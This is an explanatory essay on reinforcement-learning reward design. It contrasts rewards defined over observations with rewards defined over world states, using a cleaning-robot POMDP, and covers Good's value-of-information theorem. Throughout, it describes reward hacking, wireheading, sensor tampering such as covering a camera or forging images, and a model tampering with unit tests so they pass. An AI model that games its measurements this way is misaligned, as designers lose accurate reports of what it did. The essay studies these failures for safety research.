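# Rewards defined over observations versus world states, and the incentive to stay ignorant

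## States, observations and rewards

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by giving it a numerical reward after each action. The agent adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Its designers can base the reward on the state of the world (the floor is clean) or on a sensor reading (the camera shows no dirt). The two usually agree, and a sensor reading is often all the designers have. But they can differ when the agent can influence what reaches the sensor. An agent rewarded for the reading may then gain by pointing the sensor elsewhere, covering it or feeding it a false picture. It may even give up some reward to avoid finding something out.

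The best-known illustration comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a survey of ways machine learning systems could cause accidents. Their running example is a fictional robot that cleans offices. If the robot earns reward for not seeing any messes, they write, "it might simply close its eyes rather than ever cleaning anything up". It could also cover a mess with something opaque, or hide from the people who would tell it about new ones. If the designers instead reward the robot for each mess it cleans, it may make messes so that it can clean them.

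A decade later Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, simulated a small version of this robot. It moves on a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty, and can either carry dirt to a bin or lay a rug over it. A simple sensor counts the cells that do not look dirty. Osei first ran two hand-written programs on 20 random layouts. The program that hid dirt under rugs scored the maximum of 24 on the sensor every time and disposed of nothing. The program that carried dirt to the bin disposed of 3.6 of the four pieces on average and scored 23.9, so the sensor barely distinguished removing dirt from hiding it.

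Osei then trained a neural network on the sensor score, with small extra signals that guided it towards dirt and, once it was carrying some, towards the bin. After training, it scored 23 but delivered no dirt. The score is less impressive than it looks because 20 cells were empty to begin with, and the training used a single layout. Osei also supplied the rug, which takes one action to use, while the bin takes many. The result shows that training can find an easy shortcut, but it is weak evidence of how often real sensors allow one.

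### A model that separates the world from its appearance

To state exactly where the two kinds of reward differ, we need a model that separates the world from how it appears to the agent. The standard one is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) brought together earlier work on POMDPs from operations research and connected it to artificial intelligence. Its example is a robot navigating an office building where a corridor sometimes looks like a corner and the fourth floor looks much like the seventh.

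In a POMDP, a state, s, is the full condition of the world at a moment, including facts that the agent cannot see. At each step the agent takes an action, a, and the world moves to a new state, s′. The transition rule, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of arriving in s′ after action a in state s. The "Markov" in the name means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the world came to be in s.

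The agent receives an observation, o, rather than the state itself. The observation is whatever the agent's sensor delivers, and it may leave out or misreport parts of the state. The observation kernel, O(o | s, a), gives the probability of each observation given the action a and the state s that the world reaches after it. Kaelbling and colleagues note that the observation could also depend on the earlier state, but that this would only enlarge the set of states.

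The observation kernel depends on the action as well as the state, so an action can change the observation without changing the world, as switching off a camera does. Other actions, such as mopping a floor, change the observation only by changing the world. For these actions, which Africa and Ting (2026) call task-focused in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, the kernel reduces to O(o | s). The POMDP allows both kinds of action and does not distinguish between them. Kaelbling and colleagues count this as a strength because most actions in practice affect both the world and what the agent learns. A robot that stops to ask for directions, for example, gains information but also arrives later. A POMDP can therefore represent refusing to look as an ordinary action, without special machinery.

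Because a single observation can mislead, the agent needs memory. Its history, h, is the sequence of actions and observations so far: h = (a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂, …, aₜ, oₜ). Histories grow without limit, and the usual way to compress one is a belief state, b, which is the agent's probability distribution over states, given its history. The agent's probability for a particular state is b(s). After an action a and an observation o, the agent replaces b with a new belief state b′ by Bayes' rule:

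b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum is a probabilistic forecast of the world's new state. The factor in front of it raises the probability of states that explain the observation well and lowers the probability of the others. The denominator, the overall probability of the observation, makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that a belief state updated by this rule contains everything in the history that is relevant to the present state, so the agent can forget the rest.

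Their small example illustrates the rule. A robot is somewhere in a row of four cells. The third cell is the goal, and the other three look alike. The robot begins with a probability of one third on each of these three. It tries to move east, which succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise sends it west (a wall at either end keeps it where it is). It does not see the goal, so its belief state shifts to 0.10 on the first cell, 0.45 on the second and 0.45 on the fourth. It moves east again, still sees no goal, and now puts 0.74 on the fourth cell. Both times the robot saw only an ordinary-looking cell, but it learned a good deal because it would have seen something else at the goal. It would learn nothing of this kind from a blank image produced by a camera that is off, because the image would be blank whatever the state of the world.

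A policy, π, is the agent's complete plan of behaviour. It assigns an action to every history, π(h), or to every belief state, π(b). What makes one policy better than another is the reward it can expect to collect. If rₜ is the reward at step t, the expected total reward of a policy is

E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where E stands for the average over everything that chance might do while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a task with only a few steps γ can simply be 1. An optimal policy is one whose expected total reward no other policy exceeds.

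In the original model, Kaelbling and colleagues define the reward as R(s, a), which depends on the true state and the action, even though the agent never sees that state. Engineers seldom have access to the true state either. Africa and Ting therefore define two rewards for the same POMDP: an intended reward R*(s), which expresses what the designers want, and an implemented reward R(o), which the agent actually receives and which is the only one of the two that affects its training.

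### The cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues' robot can be modeled as a very small POMDP. A room contains a mess with probability 0.5, which is also the robot's initial belief. The robot first switches its camera on, leaves it off or covers it, and the camera keeps that setting until the end. The robot then either cleans the room or leaves it as it is. Cleaning always works and gives a reward of −3, even if there was no mess. A mess left at the end gives a reward of −10. There is no penalty for using the camera, and the discount factor is 1.

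The camera is accurate when it is on and has a clear view. Otherwise the reward function and the robot both receive a blank observation:

| Camera | Room holds a mess | Room is clean |
|---|---|---|
| On | shows a mess | shows a clean floor |
| Off | blank | blank |
| Covered | blank | blank |

A camera gives the same blank image whether it is switched off or covered, but the designers built in only the off setting. A cover makes a working camera show nothing.

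We have not yet specified what triggers the penalty of 10. Suppose the designers penalize the robot when a mess exists. The robot then receives the penalty whatever the camera shows, and can avoid it only if the floor is actually clean. The camera is useful to this robot only for judging whether cleaning is worth the effort.

Now suppose the designers penalize the robot only when the camera shows a mess, and treat a blank image as no mess. The robot can avoid the penalty by cleaning, but also by leaving the mess and making sure the camera doesn't capture it. The robot doesn't have to deceive itself to do this. A blank is equally likely whether the room is dirty or clean, so it leaves the robot's belief state unchanged. The robot may still assign a 50% probability to the mess being there, but the penalty doesn't depend on that belief. Designers could score a blank differently, or base the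 penalty on what the robot believes, and each such rule changes what the robot gains or loses by looking.

### Four kinds of misbehaviour

Reward hacking, the broadest term in use, means getting high reward in a way the designer did not intend, whether or not the agent tampers with a sensor. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) mentions a block-stacking agent whose reward depended on the height of a block's bottom face. An agent can raise that face by turning the block over. The height reading is correct, but the designers chose the wrong quantity to measure.

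Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They call a proxy reward, which the agent optimises, unhackable if increasing its expected total can never decrease the expected total of the true reward. Opryshko and colleagues apply a similar test to a single step of training. They count a change of policy from π to π′ as reward hacking if it increases the expected total of the training reward but decreases that of the intended reward.

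Wireheading means taking control of the reward signal itself or of the process that produces it. The term recalls a 1954 experiment in which James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes in rats' brains. The rats could stimulate their own pleasure centres by pressing a button, and they kept pressing until they forgot to eat and sleep. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a machine counterpart in which programmers press a reward button whenever a highly capable agent does something they like. The agent works out that it would get more reward by seizing the button than by finding out what the programmers want.

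Sensor tampering changes how the reward function's input depends on the state, but leaves the function itself alone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this RF-input tampering, where RF stands for "reward function". In one of its hypothetical cases, a self-driving car discovers a bug in its GPS receiver that lets it appear to be at its destination. The reward function then receives a false position, so the car stops driving.

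This definition has to exclude ordinary changes in what a sensor shows, such as those caused by a robot turning its head. Everitt and colleagues therefore count only changes that go beyond the range the designers intended. They also judge the relation by the features of the world that the task is about, not by the full state. If an agent puts a picture in front of its camera, the picture becomes part of the state and the camera still shows what is in front of it, so the relation between the full state and the image has not changed. But the image no longer reflects the features the designers care about. By this standard, the cleaning robot tampers with its sensor when it covers the lens, and arguably does not when it leaves the camera off. If the penalty depends on the image, both are ways of hacking the reward.

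Measurement tampering is sensor tampering that makes several separate measurements all report a good outcome that did not occur. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that is rewarded when the code it writes passes unit tests (short automatic checks). Instead of completing the task, the model may tamper with the tests to make them pass. Using several measurements is a natural defence against a single bad one, and Amodei and colleagues had proposed combining multiple rewards for much this reason. They added that some bad behaviours might affect all the rewards together.

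### Where authors disagree about the words

The literature does not use these definitions consistently. The post *Clarifying wireheading terminology* opens with the complaint that people use "wireheading" for a few subtly different things, and the cover over the robot's lens illustrates the problem. Everitt and colleagues call such an act input tampering and use "wireheading" for interference with the reward function's code or its output. Two of them, Everitt and Hutter, had earlier applied the term to an agent that modifies its reward sensor to always report 1, in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Africa and Ting define wireheading as manipulation of the measurement process, which includes the cover, and treat it as a subset of reward hacking. Amodei and colleagues likewise describe reward hacking as a generalisation of wireheading. Their example of wireheading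 is an agent that plays a board game and tampers with the sensor that counts the score, but they discuss the robot with closed eyes under a different heading, as a case of a goal that the agent can only partly observe.

"Reward hacking" is also used inconsistently. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) uses it interchangeably with "specification gaming" and divides it into flaws in the reward and gaps in the environment, but describes the boundary between them as fuzzy. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" for behavior in training and "specification gaming" for behavior in deployment. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) equates the two terms, but then lists specification gaming, reward tampering and wireheading among six categories of reward hacking.

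Some of this is only a matter of labels, but the distinction between training and deployment is substantive. The post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes one common usage under which nobody can diagnose reward hacking from behaviour alone, because the diagnosis depends on the reward function used in training. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, applies the term to any cheating on a task. In a footnote that appears in the comments on that post, METR concedes that a model receives no reward for its score during evaluation, and treats the cheating as evidence of what the model learned in training.

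Africa and Ting also think the remedy depends on the category. Ordinary reward hacking, in their view, calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which the agent cannot control its reward signal. The cleaning robot example suggests that the remedies don't divide so neatly. The robot's designers could remove its incentive to use the cover by rewriting the reward to penalize a blank image as much as a visible mess. But the robot could still earn a high reward by forging a picture of a clean floor, just as easily as before.

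## Four things a reward can be defined over

The robot earns a high reward for a forged picture of a clean floor because its reward function receives only the picture. The same penalty for a mess would work differently with a different input. A reward function can take four kinds of input: the current observation, R(o); the whole history, R(h); the agent's belief state, R(b); or the true state, R(s).

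In the cleaning robot's world, the state consists of whether the room has a mess and how the camera is set. The robot always knows the camera setting because it chose it. Suppose one room has a mess and another doesn't, and in each the robot covers its lens and then does nothing. R(s) can give −10 in the first room and 0 in the second, but R(o) must give the same number in both because the robot receives the same blank image. R(h) and R(b) must also give the same number in both, because the robot took the same actions and received the same observations, so its history and belief state are the same.

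Apart from cases like this one, R(h) is very flexible. It can express anything that R(o) or R(b) can, because the history includes the current observation and determines the belief state through Bayes' rule. The reverse is not true because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, a belief state cannot contain more information than the history it summarises.

Each row below compares two runs that end with the same image, so R(o) must give them the same score. "Yes" means the reward can score them differently.

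| Two runs that end with the same image | R(h) | R(b) | R(s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens covered, room left alone: there is a mess, or there is none | No | No | Yes |
| Room clean from the start and left alone: camera off, or covered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Camera off, room clean from the start: the robot cleans it anyway, or leaves it alone | Yes | Yes | No |
| Camera on, robot cleans the room: there was a mess, or there was none | Yes | No | No |

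In the third row, the two rooms are equally clean, but only the robot that cleaned can be certain of it. R(b) can reward that certainty, but R(s) can't, because it doesn't depend on the robot's beliefs. In the fourth row, only the history records that there was once a mess, so designers who want to reward the robot for each mess it removes need R(h) or a larger state that includes a count.

### From states to histories

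The covered room seems to give R(s) an ability that the other three lack. But an agent that cannot tell two rooms apart has to act the same way in both, so only the average over the two rooms can affect its choice. This makes it possible to replace any state-based reward with a history-based one:

r(h) = E[R(s) | h] = Σₛ b(s) R(s)

The sum weights each state's reward by the agent's probability for that state. If the robot covers the lens and leaves the room alone, it still assigns a probability of 0.5 to a mess, so r(h) = 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 0 = −5.

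Every policy has the same expected total under r(h) as under R(s). To see why, fix a policy π and a step t, and sort all the runs that chance could produce into groups that share a history. Within each group the average of R(sₜ) is r(hₜ), by definition. Averaging over the groups then gives the average over all runs:

E[R(sₜ)] = Σₕ Pr(hₜ = h | π) · E[R(sₜ) | hₜ = h] = E[r(hₜ)]

Multiplying by the discount factors and adding up the steps gives equal totals. The argument also requires r(h) to be the same function for every policy, which it is because a policy chooses actions from the history alone. Once we know the history, learning which policy produced it adds no information about the state, so π does not appear in Bayes' rule. For the robot that covers its lens and does nothing, R(s) gives −10 in half of all runs and 0 in the other half, while r(h) gives −5 every time, so both average −5.

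The two rewards therefore favour the same policies, even though only one differs between the two covered rooms. This holds as long as r(h) uses the correct probabilities. If the robot's model of its camera is wrong, its belief state will be wrong too, and so will the reward.

So the important difference is that r(h) is a conditional expectation, not that some rewards use states and others use information. A conditional expectation is linear in the belief state, which means the designers cannot set a separate reward or penalty for uncertainty. If a room that is certainly messy gives −10 and one that is certainly clean gives 0, then a 50% chance of a mess must give −5 and a 20% chance must give −2.

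An arbitrary R(o) or R(b) need not follow this rule. Designers who treat a blank image as no mess assign it 0 where r(h) would give −5. Choosing a different number would not fix the problem, because a blank image should bring −5 if the robot left the room alone and 0 if it cleaned (ignoring any penalty for cleaning), and R(o) has only one value for both. An R(b) can assign these cases different values but can still depart from the average. It might impose the penalty of 10 only when the robot considers a mess more likely than not. The penalty would then jump from 0 to 10 as the chance of a mess rose from 50% to 51%.

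Most work on POMDPs assumes that reward is linear in the agent's belief, the probabilities it assigns to states. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, note that the classical reward is the expected value of a state-dependent reward under that belief, and that measures of uncertainty such as entropy do not fit this form. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0 bits when the agent is certain of either answer and 1 bit when it considers them equally likely. A linear function that is 0 in both certain cases would also be 0 when the answers are equally likely.

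Robot designers sometimes deliberately choose a reward that is nonlinear in the robot's belief state. Zhitnikov and colleagues give the example of exploration, where the robot's job is to reduce its own uncertainty. But such a reward can make knowledge raise or lower the agent's reward regardless of how the agent uses it. An agent whose reward is linear in its belief state never expects to do worse by learning something, provided that gathering the information doesn't itself reduce its reward.

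### The camera is also part of the world

A serious objection to distinguishing rewards over observations from rewards over world states is that the first kind is just a case of the second. A camera, its lens cover and the chip that stores the image are all physical objects, so if the state is the full condition of the world, it includes them. A reward for an image of a clean floor is then a reward for a state in which the chip holds a certain pattern.

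The objection can be made precise. For any R(o), we can define

R̃(s, a) = Σₒ O(o | s, a) R(o)

where s is the state that action a led to. This is the average of R(o) over the observations that the camera might deliver. By the same grouping argument as before, every policy has the same expected total under R̃ as under R(o). In the cleaning robot's case, R̃ is −10 when there is a mess and the camera is on with a clear view, and 0 otherwise. It is a perfectly good state-based reward, and it is linear in the robot's belief about the full state.

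So the word "state" is not enough to make the distinction. But Everitt and colleagues' definition of sensor tampering separates the features that the task is about from the rest of the state. They write the observation as O(S; Θ), where S is the task-relevant features and Θ is whatever determines how those features appear in the observation. For the cleaning robot, S is whether there is a mess, and Θ is the camera setting. Here, a state-based reward means one that depends only on S.

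We can test what a reward depends on by leaving the mess in place and covering the lens. A reward that depends on S stays at −10, while a reward for a clean-looking image rises from −10 to 0. We can also keep the camera setting fixed and change the mess. Everitt and colleagues define the relation between the features and the reward function's input, "somewhat loosely" by their own account, as the effect that changing a feature would have on that input. Removing the mess changes the image only when the lens is uncovered.

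The point about linearity also holds once the state is divided. A reward that depends on S is linear in the robot's belief about the mess, but the reward for the image is not even a function of that belief. A robot that is 90% sure of a mess can expect a penalty of 9 if it leaves the room alone with the camera on, and no penalty with the lens covered. Under the image reward, switching on the camera both provides information and changes something the reward depends on, so the guarantee about free information does not apply.

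Which features are relevant to the task depends on what the designers want, not on the mathematics of the POMDP. If they had built the robot to take attractive photographs of rooms, the image would be a task-relevant feature, and laying a rug over a stain before taking the picture might be good work. The same reward function can therefore be observation-based for one task and state-based for another. I think this limits the distinction but doesn't refute it, since designers usually know whether they want a clean floor or a picture of one.

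### Dewey's observation-utility maximizer

Daniel Dewey's 2011 paper *Learning What to Value* describes an agent that receives no reward at all. Dewey called it an observation-utility maximizer. It has a utility function U(h) of its own, which assigns a number to every complete history. Before each action it predicts the histories that might follow, scores each one with U, and weights the scores by probability:

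choose the action a that maximises Σₕ Pr(h | history so far, a) · U(h)

The difference matters for wireheading. Suppose the cleaning robot could rewrite its reward code so that every history earned 100. A robot that predicts and maximises its future signal would gain from the rewrite. Dewey's agent would instead score the plan with its current utility function. If that function penalises messes, a future with altered code and a dirty floor still gets a low score.

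As Everitt and colleagues note, Dewey's term "observation-utility maximizer" refers to the optimisation of a history-based reward function. U takes the whole history as input, including the agent's own actions, although the name suggests an agent with an R(o), which wants its observations to look good. If U is the sum of r(h) over the steps of the history, the agent prefers exactly the same policies as an agent with R(s), so an observation-utility maximizer can care only about whether the floor is clean.

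If Dewey's utility function U counts images of clean floors, his agent will forge them as readily as any reinforcement learner. Computing the score inside the agent removes the reward signal it could seize, but doesn't determine whether the score depends on the images or on the floors themselves. For this reason, Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, favours defining utility over the agent's model of the world.

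Goals can also concern things that none of these rewards isolates. An agent might care only about its actions, like a machine that aims only to twitch. It might care about its own internal states and try to change them directly, as the rats with electrodes did. An agent with goals about its observations would build itself a convincing virtual reality. An agent with goals about its environment would have no use for virtual reality or for directly changing its internal states.

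Behaviour often fails to reveal which kind of goal an agent has. If a cleaning robot has never discovered that it can cover its camera lens, it will clean the floor whether its goal concerns the floor or the camera's image of it. Even a refusal to enter a virtual reality is ambiguous, because the agent may care about the world outside or may just strongly dislike the sight of the entrance. The first explanation is simpler, but both predict the refusal.

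### The experience machine

Philosophers have argued over such a refusal since 1974, when Robert Nozick described the experience machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) quotes the original passage. Nozick imagined that neuropsychologists could stimulate your brain so that you seemed to be writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached. He asked whether you should plug in for life.

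If only your observations matter, you should enter the experience machine. If it matters that the novel you seem to write there exists, you have a reason to refuse, because the novel does not exist. In Nozick's 1989 version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reproduces, people inside do not remember plugging in and sincerely believe in their novels. A reward computed from those later beliefs would favour the machine, but a reward computed from the full history would not, because the history includes the decision to enter. Someone who judges the two futures by what they know before entering can refuse, as Dewey's agent can.

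Nozick expected most people to refuse, and many philosophers took the refusal as a decisive argument against hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain affect how well a life goes for the person living it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the argument applies to any theory on which only mental states matter. *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!* (Weijers, 2013) reports a survey in which 66 of 79 students (84%) preferred reality, as Nozick predicted.

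But people may refuse for another reason: status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) illustrates it with research in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about 10% accepted an offer to swap. If the same bias explains why people stay out of the machine, it should also make them stay in if they believe they are already inside.

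Felipe De Brigard tested this in 2010 by reversing the choice. De Brigard told 72 students, in three groups of 24, that their lives so far had been a simulation, and asked whether they wanted to unplug. The groups heard different things about the life waiting outside:

| Life outside the machine | Stay plugged in | Unplug |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner in a maximum-security prison | 87% | 13% |
| No description | 46% | 54% |
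| Multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |

The prison result is weak evidence by itself, since someone who values reality may value staying out of prison more. The Monaco result is stronger evidence because life there would be both real and luxurious, yet half the students preferred the simulated life they knew. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, still defends the status quo explanation and adds risk aversion as another possible influence.

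The comparison is weak because the groups were small and De Brigard never asked any of them Nozick's original question, so the 84% comes from different students in a different survey. Basil Smith also objected that anyone who unplugs loses every relationship they have. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter when the choice is to enter a machine, by asking Americans whether they should accept a permanent place in one. Of 140 respondents, 42% said yes. Among 101 others who read that their friends and family had already entered machines of their own, 68% said yes.

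Relationships evidently explain much of why people prefer reality, but this does not support the view that only experience matters. Both versions of the machine offered the experience of being with enhanced versions of one's favourite people. The versions differed in whether the real people were still outside the machine, which is a fact about the world. De Brigard's students faced the opposite situation, because the relationships they would lose by unplugging had been simulated all along.

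None of these surveys isolates the question in the covered room example, which is whether two situations can differ in value when they look the same to whoever is in them. Roger Crisp came closer in 2006 by comparing two lives with identical experiences, one real and one lived in a machine. Rowland surveyed people about a related case, in which a stranger must choose between reality and a machine, will be equally happy in either, and will not remember choosing. Of 81 respondents, 73 said the stranger should choose reality.

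The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this result badly flawed because Rowland did not let people call the two lives equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If the rest had been indifferent, they should also have split about evenly between the two options, but they did not. The survey is small, but it suggests that most people rank lives by more than how those lives feel, at least when choosing reality would not make them less happy.

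## Why free information never hurts an agent that cares about states

The cleaning robot that cares about states loses 10 whenever a mess remains on the floor, whatever its camera shows. With the camera off, it knows only that there is a 50% chance of a mess. Cleaning always gives −3, while leaving the room alone gives −5 on average, so the robot cleans. With the camera on, it can clean only when it sees a mess, so it loses 3 half the time and nothing the other half, for an average of −1.5.

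The difference of 1.5 is the value of information, which is the best expected reward when the agent learns something before acting minus the best expected reward when it does not. The robot would give up any amount of reward below 1.5 to have its camera on. If switching the camera on drained battery charge worth 2 units of reward, the robot would leave it off, but only to save the battery, and it would still accept the same picture for free.

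In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) explain why this holds in general using a table like the one below, which is filled in for the robot. Each picture has a probability of 0.5.

| | Camera shows a mess | Camera shows a clean floor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the room | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| Leave it alone | −10 | 0 | −5 |
| Better action for each picture | −3 | 0 | −1.5 |

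Without a picture, the robot has to choose one action for both columns, so the best it can get is the higher of the two averages, −3. With a picture, it can take the best entry in each column, for an average of −1.5. Whatever numbers are in the table, the average of the maxima is never lower than the maximum of the averages.

### Good's theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the general result in 1967, in *On the Principle of Total Evidence*. An agent has to choose an action a, and its reward R(s, a) depends only on that action and the state s. Before choosing, it can make a free observation. Good proved that the agent's expected reward from observing first is at least as high as from choosing immediately. It is strictly higher unless one action would be best after every possible observation.

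The proof compares two quantities. An agent that chooses immediately expects

V(now) = maxₐ Σₛ b(s) R(s, a)

where b(s) is its probability for state s. An agent that observes first will choose the best action for its new belief state, b(s | o), so it expects

V(look) = Σₒ Pr(o) · maxₐ Σₛ b(s | o) R(s, a)

By Bayes' rule, Pr(o) · b(s | o) = b(s) · Pr(o | s). So we can define

g(o, a) = Σₛ b(s) Pr(o | s) R(s, a)

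which is the share of action a's expected reward that comes from the cases where the agent would observe o. Adding up these shares over all observations gives the action's whole expected reward, because the probabilities Pr(o | s) sum to 1 for each state. Therefore

V(look) = Σₒ maxₐ g(o, a)

V(now) = maxₐ Σₒ g(o, a)

As Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, the two expressions differ only in the order of summing and maximising. Let a* be the best action for an agent that doesn't look. For each observation o, the best action gives at least g(o, a*), since a* is one of the options. Summing over the observations gives V(look) ≥ V(now).

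For the robot, a* is cleaning. If the camera shows a mess, cleaning is still best, so the picture adds no reward. If the camera shows a clean floor, the robot can skip cleaning and avoid losing 3. This happens half the time, so the expected gain is half of 3, or 1.5.

Leonard Savage had given a shorter argument in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954): "the person is free to ignore the observation" (quoted by Wheeler in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*). An agent that makes an observation can still act as if it had not, so it can achieve whatever it could have achieved without the observation.

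The theorem is about expected reward, so looking can still turn out badly in a particular case. A camera that is usually right may still show a clean floor when there is a mess, and the robot will then lose 10 instead of the 3 it would have lost without looking. But the robot can't predict when this will happen, and on average it gains from looking.

The value of a look also depends on how uncertain the robot is. If p is its probability of a mess, its expected reward is the larger of −3 and −10p without looking, and −3p with an accurate look. The look is worth nothing when the robot is already certain and 1.5 when p is 0.5. Its value peaks at 2.1 when p is 0.3, where the robot has no preference between cleaning and leaving the room alone.

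On a graph, the reward without looking is a convex line that falls steeply and then runs flat. The reward with an accurate look is a straight line joining the two ends of the first line, so it never lies below it. Skyrms uses this convexity to extend the theorem beyond Bayes' rule. The agent may change its beliefs in any way, provided it trusts the change in advance. This means that if it supposes it will later assign a probability of 0.7 to a mess, it must now assign 0.7 to a mess on that supposition.

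### Hosiasson and Ramsey

Good wrote his note to answer a puzzle that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised in 1957. Suppose you are thinking of betting on a horse called Eclipse. You can work out its chance of winning from just the fact that the champion jockey will ride it, or from everything you know. Ayer was attacking the view that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and some evidence. On that view both answers are correct, so Ayer asked why we should bet on the second. Good answered that we can expect to win more by using all our evidence.

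Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces this answer back before Good, to a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. She compared two people who bet repeatedly on the same kind of event, one of whom knows more about each case. In Torsell's illustration, they bet on whether coins drawn from a bag will land heads. The average chance of heads is 0.5, but red coins have a chance of 0.8 and blue coins 0.3. Someone who can't see the colours will choose the same gamble every time. Someone who can see them may choose differently for red and blue, but only when another gamble has a higher expected gain, so their total expected gain is at least as high.

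Hosiasson's argument covers only this repeated betting problem and relies on assumptions about how often each kind of case occurs. Good's argument is more general but uses the same mathematical step.

Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, had also proved a version in two manuscript pages, which Skyrms found in the Cambridge archives in 1986. Ramsey treated the agent's best expected gain as a function of the probability it assigned to a proposition and argued that this function must be convex.

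### More and less informative cameras

Good compared looking with not looking. The statistician David Blackwell had already compared one source of information with another in *Comparison of Experiments* (1951). Pettigrew (2024) notes in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry* that Blackwell's paper is the standard reference among economists. In Blackwell's ordering, one signal is at least as informative as another if we can turn the first into a copy of the second by adding random noise, without knowing the state.

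Suppose the robot's camera is right 80% of the time, whether or not there is a mess. We can turn it into a camera that is right 70% of the time by reversing one report in six at random. The 80% camera is therefore more informative. It is worth 0.5 to the robot. The 70% camera is worth nothing, because even after a report of a clean floor, cleaning the room is still at least as good as leaving it alone.

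Blackwell proved that one signal ranks at least as high as another exactly when every agent, whatever its initial beliefs and rewards, expects to do at least as well with the first as with the second. One direction is easy to prove, because an agent with the better signal can add noise to turn it into the worse one, then act as it would have with the worse one. A blank image ranks below every other signal, since we can make one by erasing any picture. Good's theorem is the special case in which the worse signal is blank.

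Many pairs of signals have no order. Imagine a jumpy camera that always reports a mess when there is one, but also reports one in half of all clean rooms. A short-sighted camera makes the opposite mistake: it never reports a mess in a clean room, but it misses half of all messes. Which one is worth more depends on what cleaning costs:

| | Value if cleaning costs 3 | Value if cleaning costs 7 |
|---|---|---|
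| Jumpy camera | 0.75 | 0 |
| Short-sighted camera | 0 | 0.75 |

When cleaning takes little effort, the robot cleans unless it is sure the room is clean, and it can be sure of that only with the jumpy camera. When cleaning takes a lot of effort, the robot cleans only if it is sure there is a mess, which requires the short-sighted camera. Neither camera makes either robot worse off than having no camera.

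### What the theorem assumes

Good's proof is valid, so any exception must break one of its premises:

- The agent maximises expected reward, using a single exact probability for each state.
- The possible observations exclude one another, and the agent knows which one it has made.
- The agent is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best action according to its present reward function.
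- Looking does not change the state or the available actions, and the agent's choice of action is not evidence about the state.
- The reward depends on the state and the action, and never on the looking itself.

Philosophers and economists have found cases that break each of these. Some require an agent with unusual probabilities or an unusual decision rule, and an ordinary planning agent would never meet them, but others could affect almost any agent.

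### Exceptions that need an unusual agent

Bradley and Steele consider an agent that has a range of probabilities instead of the single probability the theorem assumes. In their example, two urns contain ten marbles each. Ten of the marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent has no idea how the colors are divided between the urns. A fair coin selects an urn, and someone draws a marble from it. The agent can take a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

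The chance of black is 0.5, so the bet has an expected value of 1. But if the agent learns which urn the coin selected, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain any number of black marbles. The expected value then ranges from −1 to 3. A cautious agent that judges each option by its lowest expected value will refuse the bet and get 0. It can foresee this, so it would pay up to 1 to avoid learning which urn it is. Grünwald and Halpern likewise argue in *When Ignorance is Bliss* that such an agent can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

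Bradley and Steele think it is irrational to pay to avoid free evidence, but they blame the cautious rule, not the range of probabilities. They prefer a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if some other option is better under every probability in the range. This rule can allow the agent to pay to avoid evidence but never requires it. A standard POMDP planner doesn't face the problem because it has exact probabilities, but a planner built to guard against the worst of several possible models could.

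Other exceptions arise when an agent does not maximise expected reward. Many people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Many of them also prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No one who maximises expected utility can have both preferences.

Ahmed and Salow show in *Don't Look Now* that the Allais preferences lead to information avoidance. Suppose a number from 1 to 100 settles each gamble, and you can find out in advance whether it is above 11. If it is, your choice makes no difference. If it isn't, both problems become the same choice, between $1 million for certain and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. You would then have to choose the same way in both, which goes against your original preference in one of them, so in that problem you would rather not know.

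One reply is that avoiding free evidence is so unreasonable that it discredits any preferences that lead to it. Ahmed and Salow answer that this assumes what it needs to prove, since partial evidence can mislead and a risk-averse person may care about that. The dispute does not arise in standard reinforcement learning, which maximises expected reward by design.

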